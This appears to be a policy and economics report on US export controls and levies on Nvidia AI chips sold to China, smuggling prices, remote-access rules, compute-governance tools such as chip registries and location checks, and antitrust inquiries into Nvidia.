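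The White House (2026) announced the 25% charge as a tariff on imports. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains how it raises money from exports. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, and the new licences require a laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China. Bringing them in for the test triggers the tariff. The importer cannot reclaim the tariff when the chips leave, and chips that stay in American data centres are exempt. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government chose an import tariff.

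The next table shows how much Nvidia would have left from an H200 that sells for $26,000 under different levies. It assumes a production cost of $4,300, which is the H100 estimate plus $1,000 of extra memory, and applies the levy to the full selling price.

| Levy | Paid to the government | Nvidia's gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $21,700 | 83% |
| 15% | $3,900 | $17,800 | 68% |
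| 25% | $6,500 | $15,200 | 58% |
| 50% | $13,000 | $8,700 | 33% |

Nvidia would have made money on each chip even at Trump's opening demand. A seller with a 20% gross margin would lose money under a 25% levy unless it raised its price, so a levy this large works only because Nvidia's markup is so high.

Nvidia also has little reason to pass the levy on to buyers. A 25% levy on revenue raises the most profitable price by as much as a one-third rise in production cost would, and production cost is a small part of the price. In the hypothetical market used earlier to explain shortages, a single seller with plenty of capacity charges $33,200 for a chip that costs $6,400 to make. The levy would raise its most profitable price by 3%, to about $34,300. This fits Nvidia's statement that it could not pass on any of the tariff, so the levy probably adds little to the price of compute in China.

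The levy does change which buyers Nvidia prefers. Nvidia keeps $19,500 from an H200 sold in China for $26,000, but the full $26,000 from one sold elsewhere. If chips are scarce, Nvidia should fill orders from elsewhere first, unless Chinese buyers offer at least about $34,700.

### When a sale to China displaces another buyer

During a shortage, selling a chip in China may leave one fewer for other buyers. Supporters of tighter controls use this argument to answer the claim that sales to China do not hurt American companies.

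The argument that chips made for China displace chips for other buyers is strong for the H20. Its processor is the same size as the H100's, and it has 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory to the H100's 80 GB. Epoch AI cites analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. Each one used packaging capacity, the scarcest input that year, that could have gone to an H100. If Nvidia would otherwise have made a million H100s, other buyers lost that much computing power, while Chinese buyers gained the equivalent of 150,000 H100s. A rule that lowers a chip's speed but not its use of scarce inputs makes displacement worse.

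Memory is the scarce part of the H200. US officials approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to China in the six months to May 2026. Those chips contain enough memory for about 430,000 B200s, which would have the combined peak speed of almost a million H100s. Other buyers would therefore lose 1.7 units of computing power for every unit that Chinese buyers gained.

These calculations assume that the manufacturer would otherwise have used the parts in other buyers' chips, which is true only if a shared component limits production. In mid-2025, for example, making an H200 took no packaging capacity from other chips, because it uses the older version of CoWoS, which had spare capacity, but it did use memory that Blackwell needed. If buyers' budgets limit sales instead, as they may have done while rents fell in 2025, factories can supply both China and everyone else.

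Chips made for China displace other customers' chips when the manufacturer commits the parts, not when it ships the finished product. When officials stopped Nvidia in April 2025 from selling H20s it had already made, no other customer got a Blackwell as a result. Blocking sales of the roughly 700,000 unsold H200s that Nvidia held at the end of 2025 would likewise free no parts for others. But if Nvidia expects officials to allow such sales eventually, it has a reason to keep making chips for China, which does take parts from other customers.

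Over several years, a large and dependable Chinese market might also persuade memory makers to build factories, which would increase the supply for everyone. But export policy has changed too often since 2022 for memory makers to rely on Chinese demand.

The other possible effect is a higher price. Huang puts the Chinese market at about $100 billion a year, which is 23% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its October 2026 rate. If Chinese demand returned on that scale while supply was fixed, the price would have to rise to balance the market. The rise would be about 11% if a 1% price increase reduces demand by 2%, and 23% if it reduces demand by 1%. In both cases, existing customers would get about a fifth fewer chips. Huang had an incentive to give a large figure, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

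The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) wrote the displacement argument into US licensing policy. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from customers in the United States beyond normal lead times or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China also cannot exceed half the number shipped to American customers. If officials applied that cap to their approvals, 580,000 H200s for China implies at least 1.16 million for the United States.

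The certificates have gaps. Foundries make processors, so the clause on foundry capacity probably does not cover memory, which was the scarcer input in late 2025. "Normal lead times" are long in a shortage, which makes a delay hard to prove. The test also does not cover buyers in Europe or Japan, who compete for the same parts.

### Lost sales and Huawei

Controls can also reduce Nvidia's income. Epoch AI estimates that China accounted for 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales while the H800 was on sale and about 13% of its revenue in 2024. If factories have spare capacity, Nvidia loses the whole profit on each chip it would have sold to those customers. In a shortage it loses much less, because it can sell chips made from the same parts to other customers.

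Nvidia's recent forecasts fit the shortage case. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects $130 billion of revenue in the quarter to January 2027, up from $115.8 billion, while assuming no revenue from data-centre computing products in China. Some of the increase comes from an extra week in the quarter. Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%. It would still earn more if it could sell to China without giving up other sales, but its operating expenses are such a small share of its revenue that it doesn't need the extra revenue for research.

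The larger long-run effect may be on Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for 3% of the AI computing capacity sold worldwide in the third quarter of 2024 and 6% of the spending. A dollar spent on its chips therefore bought about half as much computing power as the average dollar. Because the shares are rounded, the true ratio could be between 0.4 and 0.65.

That was worse value than an H100 but better than the H20's 0.31. Chinese companies still bought about $12 billion of H20s in 2024, probably because the H20 had much faster memory than Huawei's chips of the time and ran CUDA. US policy also affects Huawei's prices. If Chinese companies could freely buy H200s at $26,000, a buyer who cared only about peak speed would pay Huawei about half as much as in 2024. A ban removes that competition and allows Huawei to charge more.

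Higher prices do not immediately produce more chips, because Huawei depends on Chinese factories and scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the export controls cover both chipmaking equipment and HBM. If Huawei is already selling all it can make, a ban on Nvidia chips first raises Huawei's profit margin. The extra profit, along with advance orders from large Chinese customers, can then pay for factories and for software to replace CUDA. The controls may therefore reduce China's computing power for several years but leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards.

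Domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market by August 2026, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). This was partly because of American policy and partly because the Chinese government was limiting imports.

### What black-market prices show

Smugglers' prices are evidence of what restricted buyers will pay. Epoch AI notes "street" prices of $35,000 to $69,000 for the H800, compared with about $30,000 for an H100 elsewhere in 2023. That is a premium of 17% to 130%, though Epoch AI thinks the top of the range is almost certainly unrepresentative.

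The alternatives to smuggling limit the premium on smuggled chips. In 2024, a Chinese company that needed peak speed could have bought 6.7 H20s in place of each H100, for about $82,000. It should have been willing to pay up to that much for one smuggled H100, or more if it valued having fewer servers. A company could also rent an H100 abroad for about $2 an hour, or $70,000 over four years. That rent includes the building and electricity, so it limits the price of a smuggled chip to well below $70,000. Reported street prices are below these limits, but restrictions on renting abroad could raise street prices.

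*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), uses trade records to estimate the scale. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports sending to China. Some of the gap is ordinary, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it shipped them. The records also include servers without AI chips. The servers in the trade they examined average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which Nanos and colleagues cite as evidence that many contain AI chips.

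That value gives little sign of a large premium. It works out to $44,000 to $56,000 per GPU for an eight-GPU server, while open-market sellers were asking about $40,600 per GPU for H100 servers and $68,000 for B300 servers. But ordinary servers pull the average down, and declared customs values may be too low, so the final buyer could be paying much more.

Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade visible in public records was worth at least $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that is about 220,000 GPUs. They also say that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. For comparison, OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. The 1.5-gigawatt figure draws on private data that outsiders cannot check, and the trade records alone support a much smaller number of chips.

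### The rules in December 2026

US policy now allows some direct sales to China, but few chips are being shipped. From December 2025 to May 2026, officials approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent received approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. The official records carry the label "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

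China's government has held back the rest. James reports that in August Beijing licensed the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, but companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November because the government had not approved large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

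Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, enough to buy roughly 90,000 H200s at $26,000 each. In November, interim chief executive Colette Kress said that Nvidia had stopped these shipments and left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. The licensing policy and the 25% tariff remain in place, so sales could resume if both governments and Nvidia agreed.

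The rules also apply to Chinese companies abroad. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, guidance from May 2026 confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever the chips are going. Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for these chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The limit applies to one data centre or to several operating as a single system. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule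 also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American companies.

The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. Running at 35% of peak speed for 90 days, the H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The H100s would cost about $20 million, and the GB300s $8.5 million. Because the limit is fixed in TPP, companies will reach it with smaller budgets as chips improve. The same is true of the operation thresholds in AI laws.

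The Bureau presented the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as a way to align remote access with the existing limits on shipments. The rule closes what was probably the cheapest legal source of computing power for many Chinese developers, who could rent abroad at close to the world price. Nanos and colleagues report that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. That should make chips slightly cheaper for other buyers, at least until the operators have sold them.

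Congress may soon go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, which are a generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. Negotiators have also been discussing the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way to detect diversion, such as location checks or audits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the audits need not be random and that the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. If the checks worked, smuggled chips would become scarcer and their price should rise. None of these measures had become law by 5 December.

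### The case for tighter controls

A ban on better chips keeps the price of compute in China high. A Chinese buyer who switched from the H20 to the H200 would pay about two-thirds less per unit of TPP. The 580,000 H200s that US officials approved have the same combined peak speed as 3.9 million H20s, nearly four times as many H20s as Nvidia is thought to have sold in 2024.

Huawei probably could not have supplied as much computing power in a year as the approved H200s alone would have given China. The world added roughly 13 million H100-equivalents of computing power in 2025, so if Huawei's share was still 3%, it made about 400,000. This estimate is rough because Huawei's share may have changed since 2024, but it suggests that American chips would add a lot to what China can make for itself.

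Supporters can also argue that tighter controls cost Nvidia little during a shortage. Nvidia raised its forecasts while assuming no data-centre compute revenue from China, and other customers could use the same memory and wafers. This argument would weaken if supply caught up with demand, because Nvidia would then lose sales without American buyers gaining any chips. Falling rents and unsold servers in late 2026 may be an early sign that supply is catching up. The argument about Chinese costs would remain.

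### The case for selling

Huang mainly argues that leaving the Chinese market strengthens Nvidia's competitors. He called conceding the market "a disservice to our country" in an April interview, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). CUDA ties Chinese developers to Nvidia only while they can buy its chips. Once they have done the work of switching to Huawei, they have little reason to come back.

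Beijing's restrictions are some of the best evidence for this view. Beijing is leaving hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong while Chinese companies are short of computing power, which makes sense only if it thinks imports would hold back domestic chipmakers. But the same restrictions weaken the practical case for looser US rules. If Beijing admits only the American chips that Huawei cannot replace, looser rules would relieve China's shortage without taking much business from Huawei.

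Legal sales would also raise money for the US government. If Nvidia sold all 580,000 approved H200s at $26,000 each, the 25% tariff would raise about $3.8 billion. The sales in the quarter to October would have raised about $600 million. When Chinese companies get chips through smugglers, the government collects nothing and has no say in who uses them. Selling older chips legally could reduce the smuggling premium and give officials more information about the buyers.

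Legal H200 sales would mainly replace smuggling of chips from the same generation, and companies that use memory-bound models would benefit most. An H200 costs 2.3 times as much per unit of total processing performance (TPP) as a Blackwell GB300, so a company that wants Blackwell chips for training would still be willing to pay a premium of up to about 130% for smuggled ones.

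## Concentrated supply as a tool of governance and a target of competition policy

Governments can restrict sales of AI chips because few companies make them. Having few competitors also helps Nvidia charge about four times its production costs, and competition authorities in several countries are investigating the company. If they made the market more competitive, chips would probably get cheaper and more companies would sell them. Governments might then find it harder to track computing power or keep it from particular users.

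### Why chips are easier to govern than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the main argument for regulating AI through computing power, or "compute". They give four reasons:

- **Detectability.** Large-scale AI work takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can cut off its users, and two people cannot use the same computing power at once.
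- **Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections.
- **Concentrated supply.** Very few companies do the key steps in making the chips, and nobody can expand output quickly.

Data and algorithms lack most of these properties, because anyone can easily copy them once they are public. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far governments can control where people work.

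Governments could use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, to steer resources towards useful projects, and to enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues also warn that a register of who owns how much computing power would attract spies, and that monitoring could invade people's privacy or concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it. They add that compute rules would miss specialised models that are dangerous but need little computation. The 19 co-authors disagree about which measures would be desirable.

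The paper treats concentration mainly as an advantage for regulators. It mentions only in a footnote that competition authorities were looking for ways to reduce that concentration.

### Which stage gives control

Each stage of the supply chain gives a government a different kind of control.

| Stage | Main companies | What a government could do there | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Limit new factories | Existing machines keep working |
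| Manufacturing and packaging | TSMC | Count chips and vet the designers who order them | TSMC may not know the final user |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Limit output and check chip counts | The makers may not know the final user |
| Chip design | Nvidia, with about three-fifths of AI computing power | Require security features in the chip | Other designers' chips |
| Cloud computing | Five hyperscalers, with 71% of AI computing power | Identify users and measure large training runs | Computing outside the main clouds |

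ASML has the strongest monopoly, but restricting its sales would be a slow and blunt way to control AI. New machines affect chip output only after a factory has installed them, and the same machines also make phone processors. The four main American AI chip designers used only about 10% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2025, so a general limit on wafers would mostly affect other products.

High-bandwidth memory is a more precise target. Those designers bought roughly 97% of the world's supply in late 2025, so limiting its production would have little direct effect on phones or laptops. But a government would need the cooperation of three companies in two countries, South Korea and the United States.

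TSMC has a near-monopoly and keeps detailed records of which designer ordered each wafer and how many chips the wafer yielded. Cloud firms know more about how chips are used, because they bill customers by the chip-hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 80 million H100-hours, which would be hard to miss in billing records.

### What in-house chips change

Nvidia is a weaker control point than its share of the GPU market suggests. Sastry and colleagues cite a share of over 90% for data-centre GPUs, but that market excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Nvidia supplied 61% of new computing capacity in the third quarter of 2024, so a rule that covered only its chips would have missed 39%. A rule applied through TSMC would have missed about 3%, assuming that TSMC made everything except Huawei's chips. If Nvidia's share fell to 40%, the rule on its chips would miss 60%,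 while the rule applied through TSMC would miss no more than before.

Chip design is much more concentrated by country than by company. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together accounted for about 96% of that quarter's capacity, and all four are American. The US government can still regulate both companies if Google takes customers from Nvidia, but it loses control over design when Huawei, which is outside its jurisdiction, gains customers.

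In-house chips also leave fewer records outside the company that uses them. When Nvidia sells a chip, Nvidia, the server maker and the buyer each record the sale. Google installs TPUs in its own data centres to train its own models, so only its suppliers, mainly Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers, can independently confirm how many it has. Manufacturing records are therefore more valuable to a regulator for in-house chips, but chips that never leave Google's buildings are difficult to smuggle. Google now also sells TPUs to outside customers, and it has to keep track of those as Nvidia does.

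### Registries, reports and location checks

Sastry and colleagues discuss a proposal for an international AI chip registry. Manufacturers would give each chip a unique physical identifier, and sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Auditors could then find the point at which a chip disappeared. Factories, packaging and testing firms, and cloud companies could help keep the records. Someone who wanted unregistered chips would need a secret advanced factory, which would be extremely difficult to build.

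A registry would need the companies' own records, because outside estimates are too rough. Epoch AI's figures leave about 10% of 2025's high-bandwidth memory unassigned to any of the four main designers. At $2,900 of memory per chip, that is enough for about 1.2 million B200s. Most of it probably went to other designers or reflects errors in the estimate, but it could include the memory for a few hundred thousand undeclared chips.

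Cloud firms and developers could also report large uses of computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud firms should verify their customers' identities and report heavy use to regulators. A customer could divide a training run among several clouds, so a regulator would have to combine their reports. Developers that own their chips would need to report their own use.

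Location checks, one option under the proposed Chip Security Act, are aimed at smuggling. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and have to go there and back, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a chip can seem closer only if someone has stolen the key. The method works less well near a border. A chip in Taiwan would have to reply within a millisecond or two to show that it was not across the strait.

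The designer has to build the key and software into the chip, but a government or an independent body could run the servers. That choice affects competition because if Nvidia ran the checks, it would learn where its customers, including cloud firms that also buy from its rivals, keep their chips.

### Which measures need a dominant designer

Breaking Nvidia's hold on the market would undermine a governance measure only if that measure depends on having one dominant designer. Most do not.

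| Measure | Who has to act | Does it need a dominant designer? | Does it need concentrated manufacturing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Factories, packagers, sellers | No | Yes |
| Reports on large training runs | Cloud firms, developers | No | No |
| Location checks | Every designer | No, but it means fewer designs to inspect | It helps, because factories could refuse designs without the feature |
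| Legal export limits | Every exporter | No | Yes, or buyers could turn to factories elsewhere |
| Voluntary refusal to sell | Every seller | Yes | No |
| Large levy on sales | The seller | It needs a high markup | Only if scarcity causes the markup |
| Limit on world chip output | ASML, TSMC or memory makers | No | Yes |

Voluntary refusal to sell depends most on having a dominant seller, because a buyer needs only one willing seller. If each seller independently turns away a dangerous customer 90% of the time, five sellers will all refuse only 59% of the time. A legal duty that each seller obeys 99% of the time would raise that figure to 95%. Rival sellers could also agree to refuse certain customers, but such an agreement might break competition law.

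A large levy depends on high profits. If competition reduced Nvidia's margins, the government would collect less from each H200 sold to China and might have to lower the 25% rate.

Lower prices would also increase the number of organisations that regulators have to watch. The US limit on remote access for Chinese companies is equivalent to about $8.5 million worth of GB300s. If Nvidia's margin fell from 75% to 50%, those chips would cost about $4.3 million. More companies could then afford a cluster of that size, unless chips were in short supply.

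The conflict between competition and control is stronger in manufacturing. Building more factories is the main way to end the shortages that keep prices high. If TSMC builds them, governments keep their most useful control point. If Samsung or Intel wins a large share of the orders, buyers get more capacity and better protection against an accident or war in Taiwan, but regulators have to get records from several manufacturers. The inquiries into Nvidia would not directly shift orders away from TSMC, because they concern Nvidia's software, deals and treatment of customers.

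### The competition inquiries

No authority had announced a final decision against Nvidia by 5 December 2026.

| Authority | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's deals, shareholdings and sales practices | Investigation continuing since the Biden administration |
| US Justice Department | Licensing deal with the chip company Groq | Under examination, according to September 2026 reports |
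| US Justice Department | Purchase of Hugging Face | Under review, according to October 2026 reports |
| France's competition authority | Nvidia's conduct in AI chips | Nearly finished in July 2026, with no date for a ruling |
| China's market regulator | Conditions on the purchase of Mellanox | Preliminary finding of a breach in September 2025 |
| European Commission | None known | No public antitrust case |

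According to Stan, the main US investigation covers whether Nvidia pressured buyers. *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) reported in late October that it was still under way. In November, *Semafor* (Seyfferth, 2026), a German article about the news site's reporting, counted three Justice Department matters that could concern Nvidia, only one of them about antitrust.

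Nvidia licensed Groq's technology for $20 billion and hired its top executives instead of buying the company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that officials are examining whether Nvidia chose that structure to avoid a merger review. In the Hugging Face review, officials are asking whether Nvidia could use the platform to harm rivals. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported in August that Nvidia's financing of neoclouds' chip purchases could expose it to an antitrust suit.

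French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 during a wider inquiry into cloud computing, then opened a separate case on the company. In a 2024 study, France's competition authority warned about the AI industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software. Its chief investigator, Umberto Berkani, told reporters on 9 July 2026 that the Nvidia investigation was close to its end (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). On 4 December the authority co-hosted a summit of G7 competition officials on the inputs that AI needs (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*).

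The European Commission has been more lenient so far. In December 2024 it unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for sharing GPUs among users.

China's case against Nvidia is the clearest conflict between competition law and compute governance. China approved Nvidia's $7 billion purchase of the networking company Mellanox in April 2020 on seven conditions, two of them secret. The public conditions require Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and to keep its products compatible with rivals' hardware. Since 2022, US export controls have forbidden some of those sales. China's regulator opened an investigation in December 2024 and made a preliminary finding in September 2025. Nvidia says the finding concerns its compliance with the US controls (Stan, 2026, *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval*).

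Nvidia could therefore break Chinese competition law by obeying American export law. Since April 2026 it has been able to ask China's regulator to lift the conditions, but they remain binding until the regulator does so. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said on 2 December that Nvidia had also promised China that it would keep certain technology outside the United States. He did not identify the technology, and Nvidia declined to comment.

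### A model of intervening at different layers

Besides making chips cheaper, governments can help people who use AI by subsidising computing or promoting competition among the companies that sell AI products. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) compares these policies in a mathematical model.

The model has one AI developer and two competing firms that adapt its model for their own products, as the legal AI companies Harvey and Thomson Reuters do with OpenAI's models. The developer sets a price for fine-tuning and a price for using the finished model. Each firm then decides how much data, *V*, to use for fine-tuning, which raises the quality, *q*, of its product by the same amount. Finally the firms set their prices, *p*. Demand for firm 1's product is

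*d₁ = 1 − p₁ − a(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + b(q₁ − q₂)*

where *a* measures how strongly customers respond to a price difference between the two products and *b* how strongly they respond to a quality difference. Fine-tuning costs the developer *cV*² in computing, and preparing the data costs the firm *kV*².

Qian and colleagues find that more price competition (a higher *a*) helps consumers only if *c* + 2*k* is above a certain level, meaning that fine-tuning is expensive enough. Price competition lowers prices, but it also lowers the profit from a better product, so firms do less fine-tuning. When fine-tuning is cheap, firms do a lot of it, and consumers lose more from the drop in quality than they gain from lower prices. Subsidies for computing are worth their cost only when *c* + 2*k* is low, because each dollar adds less quality when fine-tuning is expensive. More quality competition always helps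 consumers but reduces the two firms' profits.

Solving the model for two sets of costs shows how large these effects can be. The first three rows give the effect of raising *a* from 0 to 0.3, and the last row assumes *a* is 0. Neither case includes quality competition.

| | Cheap fine-tuning (*c* = 0.1, *k* = 0.3) | Expensive fine-tuning (*c* = 1, *k* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Product price | −12% | −4% |
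| Data used for fine-tuning | −20% | −3% |
| Consumers' net benefit | −20% | +19% |
| Consumer benefit from a small subsidy, per dollar | $1.75 | $0.67 |

One passage of the paper recommends the reverse, which is price competition when costs are low and subsidies when they are high. This contradicts the paper's propositions, which the figures above support.

The model has no chip seller and takes the cost of computing as given, so it cannot be used to predict what would happen if a regulator weakened Nvidia. In the model, a lower computing cost, whatever its cause, always benefits consumers and the AI developer. Halving the computing cost *c* in the expensive case raises consumers' net benefit by 27%. The two firms can lose, because cheaper fine-tuning leads them to spend more competing on quality. On this evidence, reducing chip prices is a safer way to help consumers than promoting price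 competition among AI products.

The model also assumes that the developer can buy as much computing as it wants, which matters for subsidies. Beijing's city government pays up to 30% of some companies' computing costs, from a budget of 100 million yuan a year. That is too little to move the price of chips. But if every buyer received a 30% subsidy while supply was fixed, the price would rise by 43%, so buyers would pay the same as before and the subsidy would go to Nvidia, its suppliers and the cloud firms.

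### Nvidia's own incentives

A company with high margins can easily afford to comply with regulation. Location checks that added $50 to the cost of a $35,000 chip would take less than 0.2% of Nvidia's gross profit on it. Fixed costs are a heavier burden for smaller companies. A compliance programme that cost $200 million a year would take about 0.05% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the October 2026 rate, but 2% of the revenue of a designer with $10 billion in sales. Strict rules could therefore protect Nvidia from new competitors.

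High margins also give Nvidia more reason to oppose limits on sales. If a rule blocked the sale of 100,000 B200s that Nvidia had the capacity to make, the company would lose about $2.9 billion in gross profit. At a 20% margin, the same chips would sell for $8,000 each and the loss would be $160 million. Nvidia would lose much less from such a rule during a shortage, so its opposition to export controls should grow as supply catches up with demand.

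Nvidia gains little from finding every smuggled chip, because it receives its full price when it sells a chip to a distributor, whether or not someone later smuggles the chip into China. It does risk fines and tighter rules if it ignores the smuggling. At a public hearing on 3 December (Euronews, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to testify publicly as US chip inquiry widens*, 2026), Huang said he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, "3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony," December 2026).

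The government can make Nvidia comply by threatening to suspend its export licences, since Nvidia earns $28,600 on each chip and has a lot to lose. Competition could weaken that threat, because a less profitable designer would have less to lose. Regulators can also reduce their reliance on Nvidia by collecting records from its suppliers. TSMC and the memory makers are selling nearly everything they can make, so during a shortage they would lose little if officials turned away one of Nvidia's customers.
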